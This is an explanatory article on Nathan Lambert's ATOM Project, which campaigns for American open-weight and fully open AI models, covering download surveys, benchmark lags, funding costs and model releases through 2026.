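# The ATOM Project: Nathan Lambert's plan for American open-weight frontier models

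## What the ATOM Project proposes and who signed it

The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, is a campaign for the United States to build leading AI language models that anyone can download, study and change. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, launched it on 4 August 2025 with a policy memo and a website that collects signatures. He argued that Chinese companies had overtaken American ones as suppliers of such models, and that regaining the lead would take laboratories with 10,000 or more of the most advanced AI chips.

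Lambert works on post-training, the stage after a model's initial large training run on text, which turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. At the launch he was a senior research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that builds open models, but he ran the campaign in a personal capacity. He later described doing so in "weekend cram sessions" in *Farewell Ai2*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects.

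### What "open" means here

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that a computer needs to run the model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through a product or a paid interface, as Anthropic does with Claude. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. The developer of a fully open model also releases the training data, the training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so outsiders can study how the model was made or repeat the work.

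Lambert (2026) sorted the best-known model families along these lines in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. Ai2's Olmo, which he helped build, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, are fully open. He described openness as a spectrum and put the chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle, because the company publishes much but not all of their training data.

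A permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets a company use, alter and resell a model with few conditions. Llama's licence adds branding rules and an acceptable-use policy, and Lambert does not consider a licence with such terms open source.

### How the American lead went

Meta's Llama models set the early standard for open models. Researchers adopted the first ones, released in February 2023, partly because their four sizes fitted the graphics processors (GPUs) researchers already had. Llama 2 followed that summer and Llama 3 in 2024. In July 2024, no openly available Chinese model performed as well as Meta's.

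DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. Both had permissive licences and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the day. Meanwhile, Alibaba was releasing large families of Qwen models, with a strong model at nearly every size. Meta responded in April 2025 with Llama 4, which disappointed some experts, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*. By the end of July, two more Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, had released large open-weight models.

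### The "American DeepSeek" post of July 2025

Lambert first set out a plan on 4 July 2025 in *The American DeepSeek Project*, published in Interconnects. He wanted a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1 within two years, and guessed that it would cost $100 million to $500 million. He defined the goal by scale because the models in general use had stopped growing much while training methods kept improving, so a model of V3's size built in 2027 would be far better than V3. The aim was modest in one respect, since he was asking for fully open models in 2027 with the abilities that the best models had in 2025. He estimated that the fully open models of the time were only just catching up with the original GPT-4 of 2023.

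Lambert's first purpose was to bring AI research back onto American, or at least Western, models and tools. His second, which had little to do with China, was to lower the risk that closed models owned by a few companies would become the only workable basis for advanced products. He expected the corporations to win whatever happened, but thought good open alternatives would limit the extent of their victory.

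Lambert gave three reasons not to rely on Chinese models. First, nobody would ever be able to prove that such a model could not leave weaknesses in the code it writes or use software tools maliciously, though he thought either was very unlikely in the near future. Second, Chinese companies would not engage as fully with American courts over matters such as copyright or deepfakes. Third, he expected restrictions on chip access to lead Chinese developers to steer their models over time towards a rival software ecosystem, at the expense of Western firms. He did not think further training by an American company would fix these problems, because they came from the original training and the incentives of whoever did it. Perplexity, an American AI search company, had tried something similar with R1-1776, its reworked version of R1.

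Only the legal argument depends on a model's nationality. The argument about hidden weaknesses also applies to American open-weight models, since nobody can prove that they contain no planted flaws. Publishing the training data and code would help, because outsiders could then look for a flaw's source, but that is a reason to prefer fully open models from any country.

### The August memo

A month later Lambert renamed and widened the plan. The full memo, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, appeared in Interconnects, and its argument starts from research. Scientists invent new architectures and training methods by taking existing models apart and modifying them, which they cannot do with a closed model. Lambert wrote that closed laboratories put most of their effort into the next product and leave the ideas that may matter in five or ten years to the wider community. If that community works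 on Chinese models, its attention, habits and follow-up work benefit Chinese developers.

Lambert's best example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of training models on problems whose answers a program can check. His team at Ai2 coined the term in 2024, in a project that aimed to post-train Meta's Llama 3 base model better than Meta had. By the summer of 2025 researchers were doing most of this work on Qwen, because Qwen was strong at mathematics and code. The example shows a real shift to Qwen, but also that American researchers could use it without much difficulty. Lambert's answer in the memo is that the country lacks models of which it has "complete knowledge". Neither Qwen nor Llama gives researchers that knowledge.

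The evidence that the United States had lost its lead came from two public rankings. On launch day, Chinese organisations had made all of the top ten open models on LMArena, where users vote between pairs of answers, and the top three on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one score. Download figures also supported the claim. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a later survey of about 1,500 models, Chinese models overtook American ones that summer.

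Lambert attributed the loss to Meta's isolation. China had at least five laboratories releasing open models as good as or better than the best American one, while only one American company regularly released its best models. He compared Meta to a lone runner against a team of five, and thought it unfair to blame Meta for Llama 4. The comparison is somewhat simplified, because Google was also releasing its Gemma models, which the memo counts among the leading American ones. But Google kept its best model, Gemini, closed.

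The memo discusses research first, then security and trade. Some American firms avoided Chinese models for fear of backdoors or censored answers. Lambert also compared the supply of free Chinese models to the dumping of subsidised goods below cost, but he gave no evidence of subsidy or intent.

The memo proposes concentrating computing power, because a leading laboratory needs at least 10,000 GPUs comparable to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. With that many, a team of fifty to a few hundred people can run experiments quickly during a large training run. Lambert gave no calculation for the figure, which is best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb. He was more certain that the same chips spread over many small grants would produce no leading model. He considered the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that shares computing power and data among researchers, valuable but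 unable to meet this need.

The laboratories were to build large models with 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, using a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. They were also to build a family of smaller models, down to a size that runs on a phone, because most tasks do not need the largest models and researchers want to know how small a model can be and still do a given job. Lambert wanted all this "within 6-12 months, not years". He did not settle who should pay, but suggested companies, philanthropies and government agencies. The White House had praised open models in its AI Action Plan in July, and Lambert took this as a sign that opinion in Washington was turning.

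That timetable is hard to reconcile with the July post, in which he allowed two years for a less ambitious model. His own team's experience supports the longer estimate. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July of 2025 but released it in November, and its largest version had 32 billion parameters.

### What changed afterwards

The text on the website of The ATOM Project later departed from the launch memo in a few places.

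| | July 2025 post | August 2025 memo | Later website text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | One fully open model | "At least one lab" with 10,000+ leading GPUs | "Multiple labs" with 10,000+ leading GPUs |
| Size of the largest models | That of DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 200 to 600+ billion parameters | 100 to 600+ billion parameters |
| Level to reach | The frontier of 2025, by 2027 | The frontier at the time | The frontier at the time |
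| Time allowed | Two years | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |

The move from one laboratory to several is a smaller change than it looks. The launch memo already called for "multiple clusters" and for several centres that could learn from one another, although its headline recommendation was for only one. The new wording makes the headline consistent with the rest. The lower minimum model size also includes gpt-oss-120b, the model of roughly 120 billion parameters that OpenAI released the day after the launch, which would have been too small under the old minimum.

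On 23 November 2025 the website gained a list of American model builders. It names thirteen clear players, from IBM and Microsoft to small start-ups, and puts Meta in a second group of companies whose contributions had dwindled. According to a note with the list, the United States had about as many laboratories releasing good models as China did, around twenty, but many of the American ones made smaller models under tighter licences. This diagnosis is probably better than the older text's image of a lone runner, which is still on the same page and fits awkwardly with the new list.

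### How open is "truly open"?

The project's name implies full openness, which Lambert had called for in July, but the August memo is looser. It mentions an ecosystem of fully open models, but describes the release of data, code and checkpoints as "the best outcome", and its main recommendation is only for laboratories that train open models. Most of its evidence concerns models with open weights alone. These include DeepSeek and Qwen, which took the lead, and Llama, the leading American one, whose licence Lambert criticised as restrictive.

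Lambert still distinguished between open weights and full openness. Price (2025), in *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*, quotes an interview with the technology site The New Stack in which Lambert insisted that "not all 'open' models are created equally" and that full openness had to be part of the aim. The memo's goals of improving competition and supporting research have different requirements. Good weights and a permissive licence serve a company well if it wants a cheap model to adapt, but a scientist who wants to know why a training method works also needs the data. An American firm could therefore match DeepSeek with an open-weight release and address the memo's complaint about competition while doing little for research. The memo doesn't specify which goal should come first if only one can be met.

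### The signatories

The website lists fifteen notable signatories, several of whom work for organisations that build open models. Ali Farhadi was then chief executive of Ai2, Lambert's employer. Oleksii Kuchaiev is a director of applied research at Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models and sells the chips the plan depends on. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, which operates the main site for downloading open models and trains a small fully open family, SmolLM. Vincent Weisser heads Prime Intellect, a partner in the Trinity models. Percy Liang and Christopher Manning are professors at Stanford, home of the fully open Marin models. The Washington Post also described Manning as an AI investor.

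Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture firm Benchmark, is the list's other prominent investor. Soumith Chintala co-founded PyTorch, a standard software library for training models, and Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Raschka are known for teaching people to build models. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm. The remaining names are Sergey Levine of Berkeley and the company Physical Intelligence, Ross Taylor of General Reasoning, Andrew Trask of OpenMined, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had commented on drafts of the July post.

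The signatories know what it takes to train a model, so their agreement that American open models had fallen behind deserves weight. Their support for having somebody else pay deserves less, because several of them lead or work for organisations that could expect to receive or sell the computing power. No official of a government agency or grant-making foundation is on the list, and signing committed nobody to anything beyond having their name and title displayed publicly.

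Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is missing from the list of signatories, although the Washington Post included him in its early coverage. Lambert told The New Stack that signatures from OpenAI's top executives had come as a surprise. The timing makes Kwon's signature a little less surprising, because OpenAI was about to become an open-weight developer again, as Goldman (2025) reported on 5 August in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

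### A laboratory or a petition?

Lambert introduced the memo by calling it a community movement, "rather than me fundraising, starting an organization, or anything like that". But in one of the first press reports, the Washington Post wrote that the project "aims to create a U.S.-based AI lab", and Slashdot put the same idea in its headline. *Can America Catch Up?*, Rudra's article for the Linux site It's FOSS, included both versions.

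The memo recommends a certain kind of laboratory but leaves it to others to set them up, so Lambert's account is the accurate one. The confusion is understandable, though. He had written in July that he wanted to do the work at Ai2, and TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), a machine-written summary of an interview from that month, says he preferred giving existing institutions more computing power to creating a new entity. The website also asked visitors to think about what expertise or resources they could contribute. Lambert told the Post that the obstacle was largely "a coordination problem", and that earlier open efforts such as Pythia had been willing to take legal risks for the sake of science but had been underfunded.

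Lambert told The New Stack that he had never sought broad public support and had focused on key people in machine learning, along with some policymakers in Washington, so "community movement" is not quite the right label. He later called the memo "arguably a manifesto" in his Interconnects post *What I've been building*. That seems fair, since it was meant to persuade a few hundred people with access to chips, money or officials.

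Lambert left Ai2 in 2026 and by November had started a non-profit called Trillium Labs (Lambert, 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*). It works on post-training. When he left Ai2, he said he was most excited about training medium-sized open models for particular tasks, at a much lower price than frontier models. That plan is very different from the laboratory with 10,000 GPUs that the memo had asked somebody to build.

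## Whether Chinese open models lead, and how that is measured

The August 2025 memo relied on two public rankings and some early download figures. Lambert has since expanded the count into a running survey with Florian Brand, who covers open models for Interconnects and works at Prime Intellect. Their ATOM Report, published in April 2026 and revised in May, is now the main source for the claim that the United States has lost its lead. Because the survey grew out of a campaign, it matters how they count and whether others get the same result.

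### What the ATOM Report counts

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 models released since ChatGPT that take in text and produce text. They exclude image generators and embedding models (which turn text into numbers for uses such as search) because small specialised models can dominate download counts but have little influence on the technology.

The download figures come from Hugging Face, which supplied historical data on six leading developers up to 10 July 2025. Since then, Lambert and Brand have used a program to record every public model's total downloads each day. They assign each model to the United States, China or Europe according to where its developer is headquartered. This is a rough rule. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B counts as Chinese, although DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of R1.

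Lambert and Brand supplement the download counts with three other kinds of data. They count derivatives, which are models made by training an existing model further. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, gave them monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). To measure quality, they use the votes on LMArena, now called Arena, and the Artificial Analysis index.

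### The Chinese lead, and how much of it is Qwen

Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, days before Lambert launched the ATOM Project. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold in a year, and the American total about fourfold.

The other measures also shifted toward Chinese models. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Their share of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. The lead in quality came first, in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 overtook the best American open model on Arena. This lead was also smaller than the lead in adoption, as one would expect if most people who want an open model take the best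 one.

Most of the Chinese lead in downloads comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese models together had roughly 208 million, less than a third of the American figure. Qwen also accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February, nearly all of China's 70% share.

The American total is almost as lopsided, with Llama's 476.0 million downloads making up about two-thirds of it. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* points out that Meta no longer updates or supports those models. Newer American families grew from a low base between August 2025 and late March 2026, with Nvidia's models gaining 30.7 million downloads, Ai2's 14.8 million and IBM's 8.6 million.

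On OpenRouter the leading companies are different. DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model tokens in January 2026, and Xiaomi had 27.2% thanks to a model it had released in December. Meta had 37.4% in January 2025, but its share is counted as zero by August because no Llama model was in the monthly top ten. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a later OpenRouter ranking that includes closed models. Eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

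### The Relative Adoption Metric

Total downloads favour developers that release many small models, since these are cheap to run and software developers often load them in automatic tests. They also favour models that have been available for a long time. Lambert and Brand therefore devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

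D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m has had t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the number the tenth-ranked model in the same size class, b, had at that age. A score above 1 means model m has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model had at the same age. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place because one very popular model can distort an average. They use seven size classes, from under 1 billion parameters to over 250 billion, and calculate scores at seven ages between 7 and 365 days.

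For example, Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026, had 166,000 downloads after seven days. The cutoff at that age for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters was about 24,000. Dividing the downloads by the cutoff gives a score of about 7 (6.97 with the report's unrounded figures). After 60 days the score had fallen to 4.09 because the cutoff had risen to 1.5 million.

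Two American models did much better than that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.19 after seven days and 20.31 after 180, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 16.96 after seven days and 10.96 after 60. Both are in the class from 100 to 250 billion parameters, where tenth place takes far fewer downloads. For example, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek OCR, which has 3 billion parameters, had almost the same number of downloads after 180 days (21.5 million and 21.4 million), but DeepSeek OCR scored only 2.30. These figures imply that tenth place took about 1.1 million downloads in the larger class and 9.3 million in the smaller one.

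The scores are compatible with low American totals because RAM rates each model separately, while a national total adds up everything a country's developers have released. The Qwen3 family alone has 66 models. A company with a single popular release can still score very well on RAM.

Lambert and Brand take the scores as a sign that American models are popular relative to their peers. That is fair for these two, but they also faced weak competition in their size class. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu build their flagships with more than 250 billion parameters, and the ten most downloaded models between 100 and 250 billion include four older ones from the French company Mistral. Among the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion, the only American ones are two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. The scores are good evidence that developers will adopt a strong American model of medium size,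 but they don't show whether a very large one would do as well.

Early scores can also mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.59 after 90 days, with 648,000 downloads, and Lambert and Brand list it among the disappointments. Yet an appendix to the same report gives it 16 million downloads by 23 May 2026, less than three months later, which put it fourth in its class. Many people may have adopted it late, or a few automated systems may have started downloading it repeatedly, but download counts cannot distinguish between the two.

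### What a download is worth

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from scripts and software tests. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to answer millions of requests. The ATOM Report also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

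The date on which China took the lead is also less certain than "late July" suggests. Lambert and Brand filtered abnormal spikes out of the historical data, but not out of the months from August 2025 onwards. That change of method comes within weeks of the crossover, when the two countries were only 23 million downloads apart. The later gap of 428 million is much harder to dismiss, especially as derivatives and OpenRouter tokens also shifted towards China.

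A more basic limitation is that about three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By late May 2026 the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct had 206.8 million downloads, over eight times as many as DeepSeek-R1. In February six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. These figures are useful for the memo's argument about research, because academics and small companies do much of their work on small models, but they are a poor guide to who has the most capable open model. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

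OpenRouter's figures come closer to measuring actual use, but Longpre and colleagues examined them and decided not to rely on them. The service has a limited range of models and customers, and its figures overrepresent models that aren't available through another paid interface. A bank that runs Llama on its own machines would not appear in them. Lambert and Brand reply that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This holds for comparisons between countries but less well for companies, since Qwen dominates downloads while DeepSeek and Xiaomi led on OpenRouter.

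### A second count

The study by Longpre and colleagues is the best check on the ATOM Report. It is independent of Lambert's campaign but not of Hugging Face, where four of its nine authors work. The team had access to internal logs that outsiders cannot see. They counted each user at most once a day for each model and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models of every kind, including image and video generators. They also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, to limit the influence of old software that keeps loading forgotten models.

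They too found China slightly ahead. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8% and international online groups for 23.8%. Many of these individuals and groups adapt or repackage models that others trained.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported a far wider margin from the same project, 44.2% against 27.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from crediting adapted models to the original developer, which the researchers do in some of their analyses. Unaffiliated users have a share of only 13.9% in The Decoder's table. Its counts also seem less filtered, since they give China alone 2.7 billion downloads, while the paper's total for all countries is 2.2 billion. China leads in both versions, but the size of its lead depends heavily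 on whether a repackaged Qwen model is credited to Qwen.

The two surveys disagree more about companies. Longpre and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% of that year's downloads and Qwen's had 4.6%. The ATOM Report gives Qwen 325.4 million downloads by September 2025 and DeepSeek only 128.2 million by January 2026. The surveys cover different models and periods, but repeated automated downloads may well have inflated Qwen's total. Derivatives are better evidence of Qwen's popularity because somebody has to make and upload each one, although Lambert and Brand found a burst of spam among them in June 2024.

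Longpre and colleagues also found that the share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed what training data was available fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This bears on the "truly open" part of the project's name.

### How far behind the closed models

People usually measure the performance gap as a lag in months, by taking an open-weight model's score on an index and finding when a closed model first reached it. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index was almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in 2026.

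Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its *Open-weight models* also lists results for hacking skills and for visual reasoning, where the test is to follow the assembly of Ikea furniture. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Lambert and Brand's *Podcast #21* (2026), which takes its figures from the Interconnects dashboard. Raschka signed the ATOM Project, but his scores come from Artificial Analysis.

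| Date | Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models | Lag of the best American ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months | Not given |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months | Not given |
| August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | Not given |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Long tasks | 4.4 months | Not given |
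| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | 7 months | Not given |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Not given |
| 2 December 2026 | Lambert and Brand | General, usual range | 4 to 6 months (Chinese) | 8 to 9 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days (Chinese) | 177 days |

The last figure is based on Amazon's Ergo, an American model released on 1 December 2026. On the podcast the next day, Lambert estimated that it was six months behind the best closed models and said it was the first American open-weight model whose lag was in the usual range for Chinese models. The previous American leader, Inkling 2 Small from the start-up Thinking Machines, had come out less than a month before Ergo and was further behind.

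By then, however, the best Chinese model was ahead of that usual range. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Raschka found that Kimi scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, while Ergo scored 323 and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368. Closed models had reached Kimi's level three months earlier and Ergo's level six months earlier. The United States therefore remained about three months behind China in open-weight models, although its own lag behind closed models had shortened considerably.

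Comparing raw scores from different months would be misleading here. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) gave Nvidia's model 48 points on the firm's main index in May, when it became the top American open-weight model. Ergo is much stronger but scored only about 38 in December, because the firm had changed the tests in the meantime.

The lags also depend on which dates one compares. Raschka counts from the day the weights became public, and notes that closed laboratories may have had equally good models in private for some time. In *Open models recap* (July 2026), Lambert and Brand discussed Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced before releasing its weights. Lambert thought it might be another month before people could use and train a model of that size at scale. Brand was less worried, because developers had begun to give hosting companies the weights in advance.

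Brand complained that both sides pick whichever benchmark suits them, so one can call a new model level with the frontier while the other puts it a year behind. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, likewise objected that a single number does not show which abilities the open models have matched.

The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo support them both. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's internal tests, but Kimi won on eight of the nine public ones. Kimi's results against closed models varied even more. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Kimi scored 77.9, ahead of every closed model in the table, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7 and Fable 5.2 scored 70.2.

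## What it costs, who has paid and what was built

In July 2025 Lambert guessed that one fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek V3 would cost $100 million to $500 million over two years, mostly for computing. In August he estimated that access to 10,000 state-of-the-art GPUs would cost at least $100 million, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot. The memo gives no total, but a simple calculation supports both figures.

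### The price of 10,000 GPUs

Suppose that an H100-level GPU rents for $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of V3. A cluster that runs all year then costs:

10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2 = $175.2 million

Renting the cluster for two years would cost about $350 million, well within the July range. A laboratory with $100 million could rent it for 5,000 hours, or roughly seven months, which fits the memo's timetable of 6 to 12 months. The August figure must be for renting, because $10,000 per GPU is far less than an H100 costs to buy.

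The $2 rate is optimistic for short rentals. A start-up or laboratory that wants even 1,000 GPUs often has to commit for two or three years to get a low price, according to an Interconnects commentary on the White House's plans. GPUs on demand tend to cost more. A laboratory that hoped to finish in seven months might therefore have to sign a two-year contract for $350 million. At an assumed $500,000 a person, a team of 100 would add $50 million a year, bringing the two-year total for one laboratory to $450 million. The memo called for several centres.

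These sums look strange beside the $5 million that press reports in early 2025 gave as the cost of DeepSeek V3. The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report, which lists 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At $2 an hour that is $5.6 million. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs supplies 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so it could do the same amount of work in under twelve days:

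2,788,000 ÷ 240,000 = 11.6 days

DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training of V3, which would leave the cluster idle for more than eleven months of the year. Its report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which is why Lambert called the $5 million figure misleading in the memo. A developer also pays for failed runs and, under his plan, for a whole family of smaller models.

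DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs in about eight weeks, so a laboratory does not need 10,000 for a single run of that size. Lambert argues that having more GPUs lets a team learn faster. While 2,048 GPUs are busy on the main run, a laboratory with 10,000 has almost 8,000 left to test ideas for its next model, but one with only 2,048 has to wait. The speed of learning depends on the number of GPUs, with no sharp threshold at 10,000.

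### Companies, philanthropies and government

The memo suggested companies, philanthropies and government agencies as funders, but they want different things from an open model. A company that already owns the chips can start immediately, but it needs a commercial reason to give the model away. A foundation or agency can insist on the release of data and code, but $175 million a year is a lot for either to give one laboratory, and public grants take time.

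The obvious existing channel was the federal National AI Research Resource, which the memo called insufficient for "breakthrough models". A simple calculation supports Lambert's view. If the programme had 10,000 GPUs and divided them equally among 500 research groups, each would get 20. That is enough for useful work on small models, but repeating the final training of V3 would take a group sixteen years. The groups could not easily pool their shares either, because the GPUs in a large run exchange results constantly and need fast connections to one another.

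The White House's July 2025 proposals aimed to improve the market for computing power so that small buyers could get GPUs without long contracts. Interconnects welcomed this, and noted that a recent tax change, which lets firms treat training costs as research spending, mostly helped big companies. Neither measure would fund a large laboratory set up to give its models away.

### The federal award and Olmo 3

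On 14 August 2025, ten days after the ATOM Project launched, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Lambert's employer, Ai2, $152 million for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) (Ai2, 2025). The NSF contributed $75 million of public money and Nvidia contributed $77 million. The NSF used a programme for infrastructure too big for an ordinary research grant and too small to be a national facility. Jon Peddie Research adds that the project runs for five years, that Nvidia's contribution consists of funding and infrastructure, and that Ai2 will release the models with their complete weights and training data.

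OMAI's mix of funders is the closest to the one in the memo, and it supports full openness, but it is much smaller than the memo's request. Its $152 million over five years is about $30 million a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 1,700 GPUs year-round, even if Ai2 spent nothing on staff.

The campaign cannot have caused the award, because the NSF does not solicit, review and approve a grant of that size in ten days. The two efforts did share supporters, since Ai2's Farhadi and Nvidia's Kuchaiev both signed Lambert's petition.

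Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 and is fully open, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. But Ai2 had planned it before the award, and its largest version has 32 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the memo's minimum for a leading model.

When the OMAI computers went into service, Ai2 made an economic case for this kind of openness. A closed developer uses much of its computing power on experiments that outsiders never see. If it published the data, checkpoints and methods, other laboratories could skip those experiments and build on the results. This is a good answer to the DeepSeek arithmetic, because most of the money goes to experiments. The argument applies only weakly to an open-weight release, which gives outsiders the final model but leaves them to repeat the experiments.

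Ai2 has not since built a much larger Olmo. In his farewell post in Interconnects, Lambert wrote that he never got another big post-training project going there after Olmo 3, and he mentioned a "rebuild" at the institute. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced tools for model training, research agents and multimodal work under the title "Beyond the model".

### A large model for $20 million

Arcee, a small American company, provided a better test of the memo's figures. Its business was adapting other developers' models before it began to train its own. Its Trinity Large, released in January 2026, has about 400 billion parameters, in the middle of the memo's range. The company told Lambert in an interview for Interconnects that it had spent $20 million in total and produced four models in six months. Arcee trained the two smaller models, Nano and Mini, on 10 trillion tokens each and Large on 17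 trillion, without any of the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a run.

Twenty million dollars is about a ninth of what the memo's cluster would cost per year. Arcee used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each much faster than an H100, so the gap in computing power was smaller than the gap in chip count. Even so, the memo's "entry point" of 10,000 GPUs was more than a model of this size needed. It may still be right for a model at the frontier, which Trinity Large did not reach.

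Arcee's connection with the ATOM Project is closer than most. Weisser, who signed the petition, and Brand, Lambert's co-author, both work at Arcee's partner Prime Intellect. Arcee's leaders also discussed their own manifesto for American open weights in the interview. These links show a shared aim, but they do not show that the memo raised any of the $20 million.

### What the larger companies released

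Most of the large American open models since August 2025 have come from companies that paid for them with their own or their investors' money. The table lists them alongside Olmo 3 and Trinity Large.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Parameters (active) | Licence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | About 120 billion (5 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Open-weight |
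| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | November 2025 | Up to 32 billion (all) | Apache 2.0 | Fully open |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | January 2026 | About 400 billion (13 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Open-weight |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion) | Meta's own | Open-weight |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 16 October 2026 | 501 billion (23 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Open-weight, plus post-training recipes |
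| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | November 2026 | 594 billion (17 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Open-weight |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | Amazon's own | Open-weight |

Thinking Machines had entered the field in July with a larger model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives its size as 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The company was slower to publish the weights of that model's successor. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says that customers could at first use the new model only through the company's own service, and that the weights were to follow a week later, after outside safety tests. By 1 December Amazon was listing the new model among the open-weight models in its comparisons.

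Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in the spring of 2026 and has brought other developers into a coalition around its Nemotron series. Lambert said on the December podcast, according to radio.dk's transcript, that Nvidia had already announced Nemotron 4 Super for the first quarter of 2027. He said he felt sorry for the researchers, who now had to meet a public deadline.

Of the developers, Reflection most resembles the laboratory in the memo. It is a start-up whose main product is an open model, and Constantin (2026), in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*, describes it as backed by Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reported that it already had billion-dollar agreements for computing power and deals with several US government agencies. It also had as many chips as the memo calls for. According to Marshall (2026),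 in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, the company used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which Beam made more than 100 million attempts at practice tasks.

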